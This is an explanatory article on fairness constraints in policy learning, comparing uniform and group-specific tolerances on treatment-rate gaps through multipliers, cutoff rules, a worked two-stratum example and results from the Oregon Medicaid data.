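# Group-specific and uniform fairness tolerances in policy learning

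## Learning a decision rule under a fairness limit

Policy learning uses data on past decisions to find a rule for deciding who should receive a treatment, a loan or a service. Statisticians call this rule a policy. It takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns a decision. The policy with the best average result may treat one social group far more often than another. A fairness constraint limits that difference, and the tolerance is the largest difference it allows. In most papers, the tolerance is uniform, meaning that it is the same for everybody. A decision maker can instead set group-specific tolerances, one for each part of the population. This can give better average results for the same amount of inequality, but it makes the policy harder to estimate, explain and defend.

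Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, proposed a method that falls between group-specific and uniform tolerances. It adjusts decisions separately in each income band but applies a single tolerance to all of them. They tried it on data about public health insurance in Oregon.

### From past decisions to a policy

In 2008 Oregon had money to add about 10,000 adults to one of its Medicaid (public insurance for Americans on low incomes) programmes, and 89,824 people signed up. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) describes how the state drew names by lottery and allowed the winners to apply. Cui and colleagues used data on 7,135 people from the resulting dataset. The data include 24 characteristics of each person, such as age, income, language and earlier emergency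 visits, as well as whether the person received coverage and how much they owed for medical care about a year later. The outcome is the negative of that debt, so higher values are better.

A policy takes a person's characteristics and returns "cover" or "do not cover". Its reward, also called its policy value, is the average outcome if everyone received what the policy assigns. How much a policy can gain depends on the treatment effect, which is the expected outcome with treatment minus the expected outcome without it, for people with given characteristics. But no one's record contains both outcomes, because each person either had coverage that year or went without.

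Researchers handle the unobserved outcomes in two ways, which *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) calls indirect and direct. An indirect method fits one model of the outcome among treated people and another among untreated people, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Cui and colleagues do this with neural networks. A direct method searches through candidate policies and scores each one on past data. It keeps only the people whose actual treatment matches what the candidate would have assigned, and weights each of them by one over the probability of that treatment. If people with a certain profile had a one-in-four chance of coverage, each covered person with that profile counts four times, standing in for three others who went without. Some methods combine the two approaches, including *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which uses a "doubly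 robust" estimate that can still be accurate if either the outcome model or the probabilities are wrong.

All of this assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. It also assumes positivity, which means that everyone had some chance of each option. Chen and colleagues add consistency, the assumption that the recorded outcome is the one belonging to the treatment the person received.

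Violations of positivity are visible in the data. If a state never covered anyone above some income, the data contain no evidence about the effect of covering people above that income, and any estimate from a model is extrapolation. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by keeping the new policy's actions close to the range that the old policy used.

Unmeasured confounding is harder to spot. Where it is present, the data do not determine a policy's reward, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proposes choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward instead. The Oregon study can be confounded despite its lottery, because the draw decided only who could apply. About 60% of the winners sent back an application, and about half of those applicants were ineligible, so roughly 30% of winners enrolled. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore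 used the draw itself to isolate the effect of insurance. Cui and colleagues use receipt of coverage as the treatment, so their estimates rely on the 24 characteristics capturing every relevant difference between people who enrolled and people who did not. That is a strong assumption, since people who expect large medical bills have more reason to apply.

### The best policy without a limit

Grant the assumptions, and the best policy is easy to describe. Write τ(x) for the treatment effect of people with characteristics x, and let π(x) be 1 if the policy treats them and 0 if it does not. Then

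reward of π = reward of treating nobody + average of τ(x) · π(x).

Each person adds τ(x) to the average if treated and zero otherwise, so the reward is highest when the policy treats everyone whose effect is positive and nobody else. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, traces this rule to a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Opocher explains that the rule is easy to find because the decision for one kind of person doesn't depend on the decision for another, which lets the problem split into separate comparisons. A fairness limit links these decisions, and whether a particular English speaker is treated then depends on how many Spanish speakers are.

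The unconstrained rule can itself be considered fair. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the decision to detain defendants before trial. Because detention has a cost, the best rule detains only defendants whose risk of violent crime exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the same for every race, so the rule holds all defendants to the same standard. Limiting the difference in detention rates between races gives up some of this equal treatment and therefore needs a justification.

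One reason for a fairness limit is that the recorded outcome may be biased. Cui and colleagues imagine a physician who gives minority patients lower health scores than they deserve. In their model, the right policy treats patients whose value on a certain characteristic exceeds 3. The policy learned from the physician's scores treats minority patients only if their value exceeds 4, and more data from the same physician would not correct this. Another reason is that equal access can be a goal in itself. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes an employment office with two programmes, where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. A policy that maximises reward sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses, however small the advantage. Hiding sex from the policy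 may not help, because other features correlate with it.

### Parity, conditional parity and the tolerance

The oldest form of limit concerns the share of people treated. A group is the people who share a value of a sensitive attribute, such as language, sex or race. Write p(s) for the share of group s that the policy treats. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires

p(s) = p(s′) for any two groups s and s′.

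This leaves no room for explanations. If one language group is poorer than the other, and poor people gain more from coverage, parity still demands equal shares. Conditional demographic parity makes room by first sorting people according to a feature that the decision maker accepts as a legitimate ground for decisions. A stratum is the people who share a value of that feature, such as an income band. With p(s, l) for the share of group s treated inside stratum l, the requirement becomes

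p(s, l) = p(s′, l) for any two groups and every stratum l.

For a lender, this means applicants with the same credit grade have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, though chances may differ between grades. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders and to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who compared black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. The definition's weakness is that it depends on which features count as "legitimate". *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can game this choice, and recommends leaving it to domain experts or legal officers.

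Both definitions ask for exact equality, which can be more than a decision maker wants to pay for. The relaxed form caps the gap, meaning the difference between two groups in the share treated:

|p(s, l) − p(s′, l)| ≤ ε for any two groups and every stratum l.

Here ε is the tolerance. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) contains a version of this limit called ε-conditional parity, and Cui and colleagues use the form above. Setting ε to 0 requires exact parity, and setting it to 1 removes the limit. Between these values, ε limits the difference in percentage points rather than the ratio, so a tolerance of 0.10 permits both 55% against 45% and 11% against 1%. The tolerance is uniform because the formula uses the same ε for every stratum. Replacing ε with ε_l, which can differ by stratum, makes the tolerance group-specific.

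A limit can also apply to results. Guo and colleagues cap the difference in average reward between two groups. They study a service that reminds patients to collect prescriptions. Women collected more often than men in the past data, and a policy tuned only to raise collections widened the difference. Equal treatment would not necessarily have closed it. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, give the example of a job training programme that admits everyone equally but still has unequal results because problems with transport, caregiving or money keep some participants from finishing. In the data they analysed, one group had a nearly 20% lower probability of securing an internship than another.

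Equal shares are sometimes the wrong target. For example, Bearth and colleagues note that courses in the local language would waste native speakers' time and could prolong their unemployment.

### Groups and strata

"Subgroup" can mean either a group or a stratum. The fairness limit compares groups within each stratum. In the Oregon study, the groups are people who provided their materials in English and people who did not, and the strata are three income bands: below 10% of the federal poverty line, from 10% to 20%, and above 20%. The limit compares the two language groups within each band but does not compare the bands with each other, so a policy could cover 80% of the poorest band and 20% of the richest and still satisfy it.

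Tolerances can differ only when there is more than one gap to limit. Two groups without strata have a single gap. Dividing the population into strata adds a gap for each stratum, and adding groups adds a gap for each new pair, so three groups form three pairs and ten form 45. Guo and colleagues keep the list manageable by correcting only the pair with the widest gap at each step. A gap exists only where both groups have members, so Cui and colleagues assume that each language group makes up at least some minimum share of every band. A decision maker may also ignore the strata and place one limit on the gap in the whole population, which can lead to quite different decisions.

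### A running example

Suppose an agency offers a service to a population split equally between two income strata, A and B. Half of each stratum speaks English and half speaks Spanish. The service costs nothing and has room for everyone. Within each language group in each stratum, treatment effects are spread evenly over an interval 8 points wide. All the numbers are invented.

| Stratum | Group | Treatment effects | Share with a positive effect | Gap in the stratum |
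|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English speakers | −2.4 to 5.6 | 5.6 / 8 = 70% | 0.40 |
| A | Spanish speakers | −5.6 to 2.4 | 2.4 / 8 = 30% | 0.40 |
| B | English speakers | −3.2 to 4.8 | 4.8 / 8 = 60% | 0.20 |
| B | Spanish speakers | −4.8 to 3.2 | 3.2 / 8 = 40% | 0.20 |

The best unconstrained policy treats everyone with a positive effect, which gives the shares and gaps in the table. In A, it treats 70% of English speakers, who gain 2.8 points on average, and 30% of Spanish speakers, who gain 1.2. That is 1.96 points per English speaker and 0.36 per Spanish speaker, with a mean of 1.16 for the stratum. The same calculation for B gives 1.04, so the policy's reward across the population is 1.10 points per person more than treating nobody.

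The agency can narrow the gap in one stratum by moving the cutoff, the treatment effect above which a person gets the service. It raises the cutoff from 0 to c for English speakers and lowers it from 0 to −c for Spanish speakers.

Each point of effect holds one eighth of a group, so c/8 of the English speakers lose the service. Their effects lay between 0 and c and averaged c/2, which makes the loss c/8 × c/2 = c²/16 per English speaker. On the other side, c/8 of the Spanish speakers gain the service although it does them slight harm, averaging c/2, and the loss is again c²/16 per Spanish speaker. The two groups are the same size, so the stratum loses c²/16 per person. Meanwhile the gap has shrunk by c/8 from each side, c/4 in all. To narrow the gap by x, the agency therefore needs c = 4x, and the cost is

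(4x)² / 16 = x² per person in the stratum.

Splitting the shift equally gives the smallest loss. If the agency left the Spanish speakers' cutoff at 0 and closed the same distance by withdrawing the service from English speakers alone, the English speakers' cutoff would have to rise to 8x. The loss would then be 2x², twice that of an equal split.

Closing the gap in A completely requires x = 0.40. The cutoffs move to 1.6 and −1.6, both groups end at 50%, and the reward in A falls by 0.16 points per person. When the gap in B is closed, the reward there falls by only 0.04 points per person. Exact parity in both strata lowers the population's average reward from 1.10 to 1.00.

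The first 0.10 reduction in the gap in A causes a loss of 0.01 per person and the last 0.10 causes a loss of 0.07, because the agency starts with people for whom the service makes almost no difference and then has to move on to people for whom it matters.

Both strata follow the same x² curve only because all four intervals have the same width. If effects in B spread over 16 points instead of 8, fewer people would have effects near zero, so the cutoffs would have to move twice as far. The loss from the same narrowing would then be 2x².

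## Tolerance, multiplier and cutoff: three quantities that can differ by subgroup

After an agency chooses a tolerance, a computer calculates the multiplier from that tolerance and the data. The multiplier, which economists call a shadow price, is the reward the agency would gain per unit if it loosened the tolerance slightly. The cutoff also follows from the tolerance, and is the threshold an applicant has to clear.

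In stratum A of the running example, the gap is 0.40 without a limit. With a tolerance of 0.15, the agency must narrow the gap by x = 0.25, which moves the cutoffs by 4x, to 1.0 for English speakers and −1.0 for Spanish speakers. This lowers the reward by x² per person in the stratum. The loss grows at the rate 2x, so the multiplier is 0.5. Loosening the tolerance by one percentage point, to 0.16, would raise the reward by about 0.005 points per person in A.

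The tolerance changes only when someone resets it, but the multiplier changes with the data. In stratum B, the gap starts at 0.20, so the same tolerance of 0.15 requires narrowing it by only 0.05. The multiplier is therefore 0.1, and the cutoffs are 0.2 and −0.2. If effects in B spread over 16 points instead of 8 and the gap still started at 0.20, the multiplier would double to 0.2 and the cutoffs to 0.4 and −0.4, even though the tolerance and the final gap would both still be 0.15.

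A multiplier is accurate only for small changes in the tolerance. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* treats it as the slope of the best achievable result as the limit moves, and shows that this slope can understate the loss from tightening and overstate the gain from loosening. A large multiplier therefore guarantees a large loss from tightening, but not an equally large gain from loosening. In A, the multiplier of 0.5 predicts a gain of 0.05 from loosening the tolerance to 0.25, and the real gain is 0.04. For tightening to 0.05, the predicted loss is 0.05 and the real loss is 0.06.

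### Unused room under a limit

Many papers call the tolerance "slack", but in optimisation that word usually means the room left under a limit, which here is the tolerance minus the actual gap. Suppose the agency sets a tolerance of 0.25 in both strata. The limit binds in A, meaning that it changes the policy there, and the gap falls to 0.25 with no room left. In B, the reward-maximising policy has a gap of 0.20, so it meets the limit with 0.05 to spare and the limit does not bind.

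When the gap is below the tolerance, the multiplier is zero, because loosening a limit that doesn't restrict the policy gains nothing. A positive multiplier therefore means that the gap equals the tolerance, a rule Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness. The multiplier can also be zero when the gap equals the tolerance. This happens in B at a tolerance of exactly 0.20, because the best policy would have that gap even without the limit.

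### From the limit to a cutoff

Cui and colleagues derive their fair rule one stratum at a time. They can do this because the limit never compares strata.

Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of a stratum's people who speak English and Spanish. Each person gets a group weight ψ:

ψ = 1/q₁ for an English speaker, ψ = −1/q₀ for a Spanish speaker.

In the running example both shares are one half, so the weights are 2 and −2. The weights turn the gap into an average over individuals:

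gap = average of ψ · π(x) over the stratum.

The treated English speakers contribute the share of their group that gets the service, and the treated Spanish speakers subtract theirs. (Cui and colleagues' own constraint also multiplies each gap by the stratum's share of the population, which the formulas here leave out.)

The task is to make the average of τ(x) · π(x) as large as possible while keeping the gap between −ε and ε. That is a pair of limits, gap ≤ ε and −gap ≤ ε, because the policy might favour either group. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each limit with a charge for breaking it. Attach a charge λ to the upper limit and μ to the lower one, neither of them negative, and maximise

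average of τ(x) · π(x) − λ(gap − ε) − μ(−gap − ε).

Write ω for λ − μ and put the formula for the gap in its place. The expression becomes

average of [τ(x) − ωψ] · π(x) + ε(λ + μ).

The last term is the same whomever the agency treats, so it plays no part in the choice. What remains is a sum over individuals, as in the problem without a limit. Each person adds τ(x) − ωψ if treated and zero otherwise, and the best policy is therefore

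treat if τ(x) > ωψ.

The cutoff is the multiplier times the group weight. In A, it is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for English speakers and 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 for Spanish speakers, the same figures as before. The two groups' decisions are now linked only through the number ω, so once ω is given, the agency can again decide about each person separately.

Unless ε is zero, the gap cannot equal both ε and −ε, so at least one of λ and μ is zero. The absolute value of ω is then the multiplier as used so far, and the sign of ω shows which group the unconstrained policy favours.

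The group weights matter when the groups differ in size. Suppose English speakers make up 80% of stratum A and Spanish speakers 20%, with the same effects as before. The weights are now 1.25 and −5. To reach a gap of 0.15, the agency needs a multiplier of 0.32, which gives cutoffs of 0.4 and −1.6. The English speakers' share falls from 70% to 65%, while the Spanish speakers' share rises from 30% to 50%. The smaller group's share changes more because moving it by one percentage point involves fewer people. The policy therefore treats some Spanish speakers whom the service harms by as much as 1.6 points.

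### Finding the multiplier

We still need to find the right ω. Raising ω raises the cutoff for English speakers, so fewer of them get the service, and lowers the cutoff for Spanish speakers, so more of them get it. Both changes lower the English speakers' lead, so the gap can only fall or stay level. In the running example, it falls in a straight line. The gap equals 0.40 − ω/2 in A and 0.20 − ω/2 in B. The reward is highest at ω = 0, where there is no adjustment, and declines as ω moves away from 0 in either direction.

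Theorem 1 of Cui and colleagues uses these facts to pick ω in each stratum:

- If the unconstrained gap already lies between −ε and ε, then ω = 0.
- If it is above ε, then ω is the positive number that brings the gap down to ε.
- If it is below −ε, then ω is the negative number that brings the gap up to −ε.

The agency thus moves the cutoffs just far enough to meet the limit. No other policy within the limit has a higher reward, even if it does not use cutoffs. Suppose ω is positive. The cutoff rule maximises reward − ω · gap over every possible policy, and its gap is exactly ε. Any other policy within the limit has a gap of at most ε, so its ω · gap term is no larger. If its reward were also higher, its value of reward − ω · gap would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

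The same structure appeared earlier in work on classification, where the task is to predict a yes-or-no label. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) starts from the most accurate classifier, which predicts "yes" when the probability of a yes exceeds one half. A fairness limit moves that threshold up for one group and down for the other. Zeng and colleagues define the adjustment as the smallest one, in either direction, that meets the tolerance, which covers all three cases in one formula. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test with a fixed rate of false alarms. Designing such a test is mathematically like choosing a fair policy, since both maximise one average while holding another fixed. They also prove that each further reduction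 in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, so the increasing losses in the running example do not depend on its evenly spread effects.

Cui and colleagues find ω by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer. Suppose the search in A starts with the interval from −2 to 2 and a tolerance of 0.15. At the midpoint, 0, the gap is 0.40, which is too wide, so ω lies above 0. At 1 the gap is −0.10, so the adjustment has gone too far and ω lies below 1. At 0.5 the gap equals the tolerance, 0.15, and the search stops. With real data the gap rarely matches the tolerance exactly, but 20 halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Each step takes little computation because the agency has already estimated the treatment effects and only has to recount who clears the cutoffs.

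The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly with ω. This assumption fails when many people share exactly the same effect, as happens when the recorded characteristics form only a few categories. If a fifth of the English speakers in a stratum have an effect of 1, the gap drops by 0.20 as soon as their cutoff passes 1, and it can go from above the tolerance to below it without ever equalling it. Zeng and colleagues handle these ties with a lottery that treats only some of the people exactly at the cutoff. Cui and colleagues instead smooth the cutoff slightly during the search, so that someone near it counts as partly treated.

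Anyone who implements the method should follow the theorem rather than the printed estimation procedure, because the two disagree when the limit does not bind. In that case the theorem sets ω to zero, while the printed procedure sets the *gap* to zero, which is exact parity. With a tolerance of 0.25, the theorem leaves stratum B at its gap of 0.20. The printed procedure would raise ω to 0.4 and lose 0.04 points per person for a reduction the agency did not require. Under that procedure, loosening the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.25 would make the policy in B stricter.

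### One tolerance, two prices

Cui and colleagues describe their adjustment as "group-specific", which is easy to misread. Their income bands have different values of ω but the same ε. Similarly, the demographic parity constraint in the software toolkit Fairlearn takes one bound from the user and keeps a pair of multipliers for every group.

An agency could instead apply one multiplier everywhere. The table compares a uniform tolerance of 0.15 with a uniform multiplier of 0.3.

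| Policy | Stratum | Multiplier | Cutoffs (English, Spanish) | Shares treated (English, Spanish) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tolerance | A | 0.5 | 1.0, −1.0 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 0.15 |
| Uniform tolerance | B | 0.1 | 0.2, −0.2 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 0.15 |
| Uniform multiplier | A | 0.3 | 0.6, −0.6 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Uniform multiplier | B | 0.3 | 0.6, −0.6 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 0.05 |

Under the uniform tolerance, narrowing the gap by the last percentage point gives up five times as much gain in A as in B. An English speaker who would gain 0.6 points gets the service in B but not in A. Under the uniform multiplier, that person is just at the cutoff in both strata, and the last percentage point of narrowing gives up the same gain in each, but the remaining gap is five times as wide in A as in B. The agency can equalize both the gaps and the multipliers only if the strata happen to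 be alike.

Equal multipliers give equal cutoffs here only because each language group makes up half of each stratum. In the version of A with 80% English speakers, a multiplier of 0.3 gives cutoffs of 0.375 and −1.5.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), a paper on training models under very many constraints, observes that a large multiplier marks a constraint to which the result is highly sensitive. The natural remedy is to relax that constraint and leave the others as they are, and the paper proves that capping the multipliers amounts to this. In the running example, suppose the agency sets a tolerance of 0.15 but caps the multiplier at 0.3. Meeting the tolerance in B takes a multiplier of only 0.1, so the tolerance there stays at 0.15. In A the multiplier reaches 0.3 when the gap is still 0.25, so the tolerance there becomes 0.25. The agency ends up with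 separate tolerances without choosing an exception for either stratum by hand.

### Fixing the multiplier in advance

Machine-learning engineers often fix the multiplier without thinking of it as the amount of reward they would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. They train the model to maximize the reward minus a coefficient times the gap. The coefficient serves as ω, and training determines the gap.

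In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against this practice where a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because finding a suitable coefficient takes trial and error. In one example they cite, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and the search took seven full training runs. Trial and error is less of a problem for the cutoff rule, since trying another ω requires no retraining.

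The right penalty coefficient may also not exist. If the curve of attainable combinations of reward and gap has a dent, no penalty leads to the points inside it. The cutoff rule also avoids this problem, because it is optimal among all possible policies, and Zeng and colleagues' result on rising losses of reward indicates that the curve then has no dents. The curve may have dents if an agency insists on a short decision tree or trains a neural network to make the decisions directly. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem by randomising among several models, and they show that a problem with m constraints needs at most m + 1 models.

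Ramirez and colleagues' remaining objection concerns accountability, and it applies fully to the cutoff rule. An auditor can check a tolerance of 0.15 and an applicant can contest it, but nobody knows what gap a coefficient of 0.3 allows until someone runs the policy and measures it. If the agency keeps its coefficient at 0.3 while the spread of effects in A grows from 8 points to 16, the gap in A grows from 0.25 to 0.325 without anyone deciding to allow it. Deliberately lowering the coefficient can also pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a published tolerance is an open change of policy. Cotter and colleagues make a similar point from experience with practitioners, that a constraint keeps its meaning however many other constraints there are, but penalty weights interact.

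Fixing a penalty coefficient can still be appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties where the quantity is a soft preference, and an agency that regards a narrower gap as one benefit among several may reasonably ask how much weight to give it. But it should then publish the resulting gaps, because readers cannot infer them from the coefficient.

### Differences and ratios

So far the tolerance has capped a difference. It can also bound a ratio, for instance by requiring the Spanish speakers' share to be at least 75% of the English speakers' share. Cotter and colleagues call these additive and multiplicative slack.

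The choice between a ratio limit and an additive tolerance changes the cutoffs even when the resulting gap is nearly the same. Under the 75% requirement in stratum A, the derivation above still applies with slightly different weights, and the cutoffs are about 0.86 for English speakers and −1.15 for Spanish speakers. The policy treats 59.2% of the first group and 44.4% of the second, a gap of 0.148, and 51.8% of the stratum overall. Under an additive tolerance of 0.148, both cutoffs would have moved by the same amount and the policy would have treated half the stratum. Adding one percentage point to both groups' shares does not change their difference but brings their ratio closer to one, so a ratio limit favours policies that treat more people.

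This means a few more recipients when the limit applies to a service, but it can mean more errors when the limit applies to an error rate. Cotter and colleagues warn about a limit that caps each group's false positive rate (the share of true negatives that a model wrongly labels positive) at 125% of the overall rate. Suppose two groups of equal size have rates of 6% and 2%. The overall rate is 4%, so the ceiling is 5%, and the first group exceeds it. If training raises the second group's rate to 4%, the overall rate becomes 5% and the ceiling 6.25%. The model now complies, although nobody is better off and the second group is worse off. Cotter and colleagues report that additive limits more often gave them reasonable solutions.

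In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They consider a model that wrongly labels 2% of black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is only 0.01, but the error is twice as common for black defendants. On the ratio scale, they measure unfairness as one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, which equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, this number is never smaller than the difference. Capping it therefore also caps the difference, but capping the difference can leave the ratio almost unrestricted. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams why they had used differences when training their models, and all five said they had followed earlier papers.

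These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yeh and colleagues' case is strongest for rare events, where a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative disadvantage. Cotter and colleagues describe how an optimiser will satisfy a badly written limit, which an agency can prevent by also capping the overall error rate. Some software combines the two scales. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide gives an example in which each group's rate must be at least 90% of the overall rate, with a further allowance of one percentage point. If the overall rate is 50%, a group's rate may be as low as 44%, but if the overall rate is 1%, the allowance removes the lower limit.

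Whether a tolerance is uniform also depends on the scale, because a single tolerance on the ratio scale allows different percentage-point gaps in different strata. Suppose an agency applies the 75% requirement to every stratum. The other group may trail by 15 percentage points where the better-served group has a share of 60%, but by only 2 where that share is 8%.

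## When separate tolerances earn more reward than a single one

Under a uniform tolerance of 0.15 in the running example, narrowing the gap by the last percentage point reduces reward five times as much in stratum A as in stratum B. An agency can therefore increase reward without changing the average gap by raising the tolerance in A and lowering it in B by the same amount.

The argument rests on three premises:

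1. Narrowing a gap costs reward at an increasing rate.
2. The strata differ in their starting gaps, or in what it costs to narrow them.
3. The agency judges equity by the average gap across strata.

If all three hold, the cheapest way to reach a given average gap is to make the multipliers equal, which normally requires unequal tolerances.

### Swapping room between strata

Suppose the agency starts with a tolerance of 0.15 in both strata, then loosens A to 0.16 and tightens B to 0.14. The loss in A falls from 0.0625 to 0.0576 points per person, and the loss in B rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036. A gains 0.0049, which is more than the 0.0011 B loses, and the average gap is still 0.15.

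The next swap of the same size gains a little less, because A's multiplier has fallen and B's has risen. Swaps keep increasing the reward until the tolerances reach 0.25 and 0.05, where both multipliers are 0.3. One more swap would gain 0.0029 in A and lose 0.0031 in B.

| Policy | Tolerances (A, B) | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in the population | Reward above treating nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
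| Uniform tolerance | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0325 | 1.0675 |
| Separate tolerances | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 1.0775 |

The separate tolerances remove almost a third of the loss that the fairness limit causes. The improvement is slightly under 1% of the total reward.

These results do not depend on the exact shape of the reward-loss curve in the example, as long as each further tightening of a limit loses more reward than the last. When two strata have different multipliers, moving a little tolerance to the stratum with the higher one raises the total reward, so a plan with unequal multipliers cannot be the best. The exception is a stratum whose gap is already zero, since the agency cannot tighten its limit any further. Once the multipliers are equal, no swap helps, because any further loosening gains less reward per unit than the common multiplier and any further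 tightening loses more.

Economists reason the same way about pollution. Cutting total emissions by a given amount is cheapest when the last tonne cut costs the same at every factory, so factories that can cut emissions cheaply cut more.

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) extends the idea to any set of requirements on a trained model. The user states the requirements and a penalty for relaxing them, and the algorithm relaxes each one until relaxing it further would gain no more than it adds to the penalty. If each unit of relaxation adds the same penalty, the multiplier of every relaxed requirement ends up equal to that penalty. An agency that cares only about the average gap is in effect using this kind of penalty, because a percentage point counts the same wherever it occurs.

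The theory of Cui and colleagues also supports equal multipliers, although their method does not use them. They prove an upper bound on the reward their fair rule can lose, and the bound grows with the largest multiplier in any stratum. For a given average gap, the largest multiplier is smallest when all the multipliers are equal. In the running example, making them equal reduces the largest multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3.

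### Evidence that costs rise

Zeng and colleagues prove that, in classification, each further tightening of the fairness tolerance reduces accuracy by more than the last. Hounie and colleagues need the same property for many requirements at once. It holds when the error measures are convex. It also holds for some non-convex measures if no single case has positive probability in the population and the model is flexible enough.

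In Cui and colleagues' simulations, each loosening of the tolerance raised the reward of the estimated policies by less than the one before. The researchers loosened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.25 in four equal steps, using 2,000 simulated people in two strata. The reward rose by 0.036, 0.030, 0.022 and 0.016 in one simulation, and by 0.025, 0.018, 0.014 and 0.010 in another.

In the Oregon results, the estimated policy reduced medical debt by about $988 per person with a tolerance of zero and by about $993 with a tolerance of 0.30. The estimates had a standard deviation of roughly $60 across test samples, so they are too noisy to show the shape of the curve. Separate tolerances can recover at most the reward lost under the uniform limit. At a tolerance of 0.15, the Oregon policy was within about a dollar of the best result at any tolerance, so on these estimates the agency would gain almost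 nothing by setting separate tolerances for the income bands.

The cost of narrowing a gap by one more percentage point does not always rise. If each point cost the same in both strata, every split with the same average gap would cost the same. If the cost per point fell as the agency went on, equal multipliers could mark the most expensive plan rather than the cheapest. For example, if the agency narrows gaps by opening a Spanish-language office in a stratum, and most of the expense comes before the office serves anyone, opening one office and using it fully would be cheaper than opening two and using each by half. Short decision trees can create the same problem by putting dents in the curve.

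### How much the agency saves

For the cost curve in the running example, the saving has a simple formula. Write g for the gap that a stratum has without any limit, ḡ for the mean of these gaps, and ε for the uniform tolerance. Suppose the strata are equal in size and the limit binds in all of them. A uniform tolerance narrows each gap by g − ε, so

loss with a uniform tolerance = mean of (g − ε)².

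The multiplier is twice the narrowing, so equal multipliers mean that every stratum narrows its gap by the same amount. To bring the average gap down to ε, that amount has to be ḡ − ε, and

loss with separate tolerances = (ḡ − ε)².

The saving is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the definition of a variance. Subtracting the constant ε from every gap does not change how far apart they are, so ε drops out:

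saving = variance of the unconstrained gaps across strata.

The gaps of 0.40 and 0.20 each lie 0.10 from their mean of 0.30, so the variance is 0.01, as in the table above. Because the formula squares these distances, small differences between strata produce very little saving. With gaps of 0.35 and 0.25, the saving would be only 0.0025. Adding strata doesn't help unless they spread the gaps further apart. For example, adding a third stratum with a gap of 0.30 to the original two would reduce the saving to about 0.0067 per person.

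The formula applies only while the limits bind and no gap has reached zero. The next table compares the two approaches at different average gaps.

| Average gap | Separate tolerances (A, B) | Loss, uniform | Loss, separate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10, 0 | 0.0725 | 0.0650 | 0.0075 |
| 0.10 | 0.20, 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| 0.15 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
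| 0.20 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an average gap of 0.05, the agency would like to narrow both gaps by 0.25, but B's gap is only 0.20 to begin with. At exact parity, both gaps must be zero, so the agency can't choose how to divide the narrowing between them. At a looser average gap of 0.25, the corresponding uniform tolerance is 0.30, which binds only in A. When no limit binds, the limits cause no loss for separate tolerances to reduce.

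### When the cost of narrowing differs

So far, narrowing a gap by x has reduced reward by x² in both strata. If it instead reduces reward by a·x² in A and b·x² in B, the multipliers become 2a times the narrowing in A and 2b times the narrowing in B. The plan that loses the least reward therefore narrows each gap in inverse proportion to its coefficient, a or b. The average gap is 0.15 throughout the following table.

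| Cost in A | Cost in B | Cheapest tolerances (A, B) | Loss, uniform | Loss, separate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | x² | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| x² | 2x² | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.0338 | 0.0300 | 0.0038 |
| x² | 5x² | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 2x² | x² | 0.30, 0 | 0.0638 | 0.0300 | 0.0338 |

A reward loss of 2x² corresponds to treatment effects spread over 16 points instead of 8. If B has this wider spread, narrowing the gap loses more reward in the stratum where it used to lose little, and the reward advantage of separate tolerances shrinks. If A has it, the stratum with the wide gap is also the one where narrowing the gap loses more reward, and the advantage more than triples.

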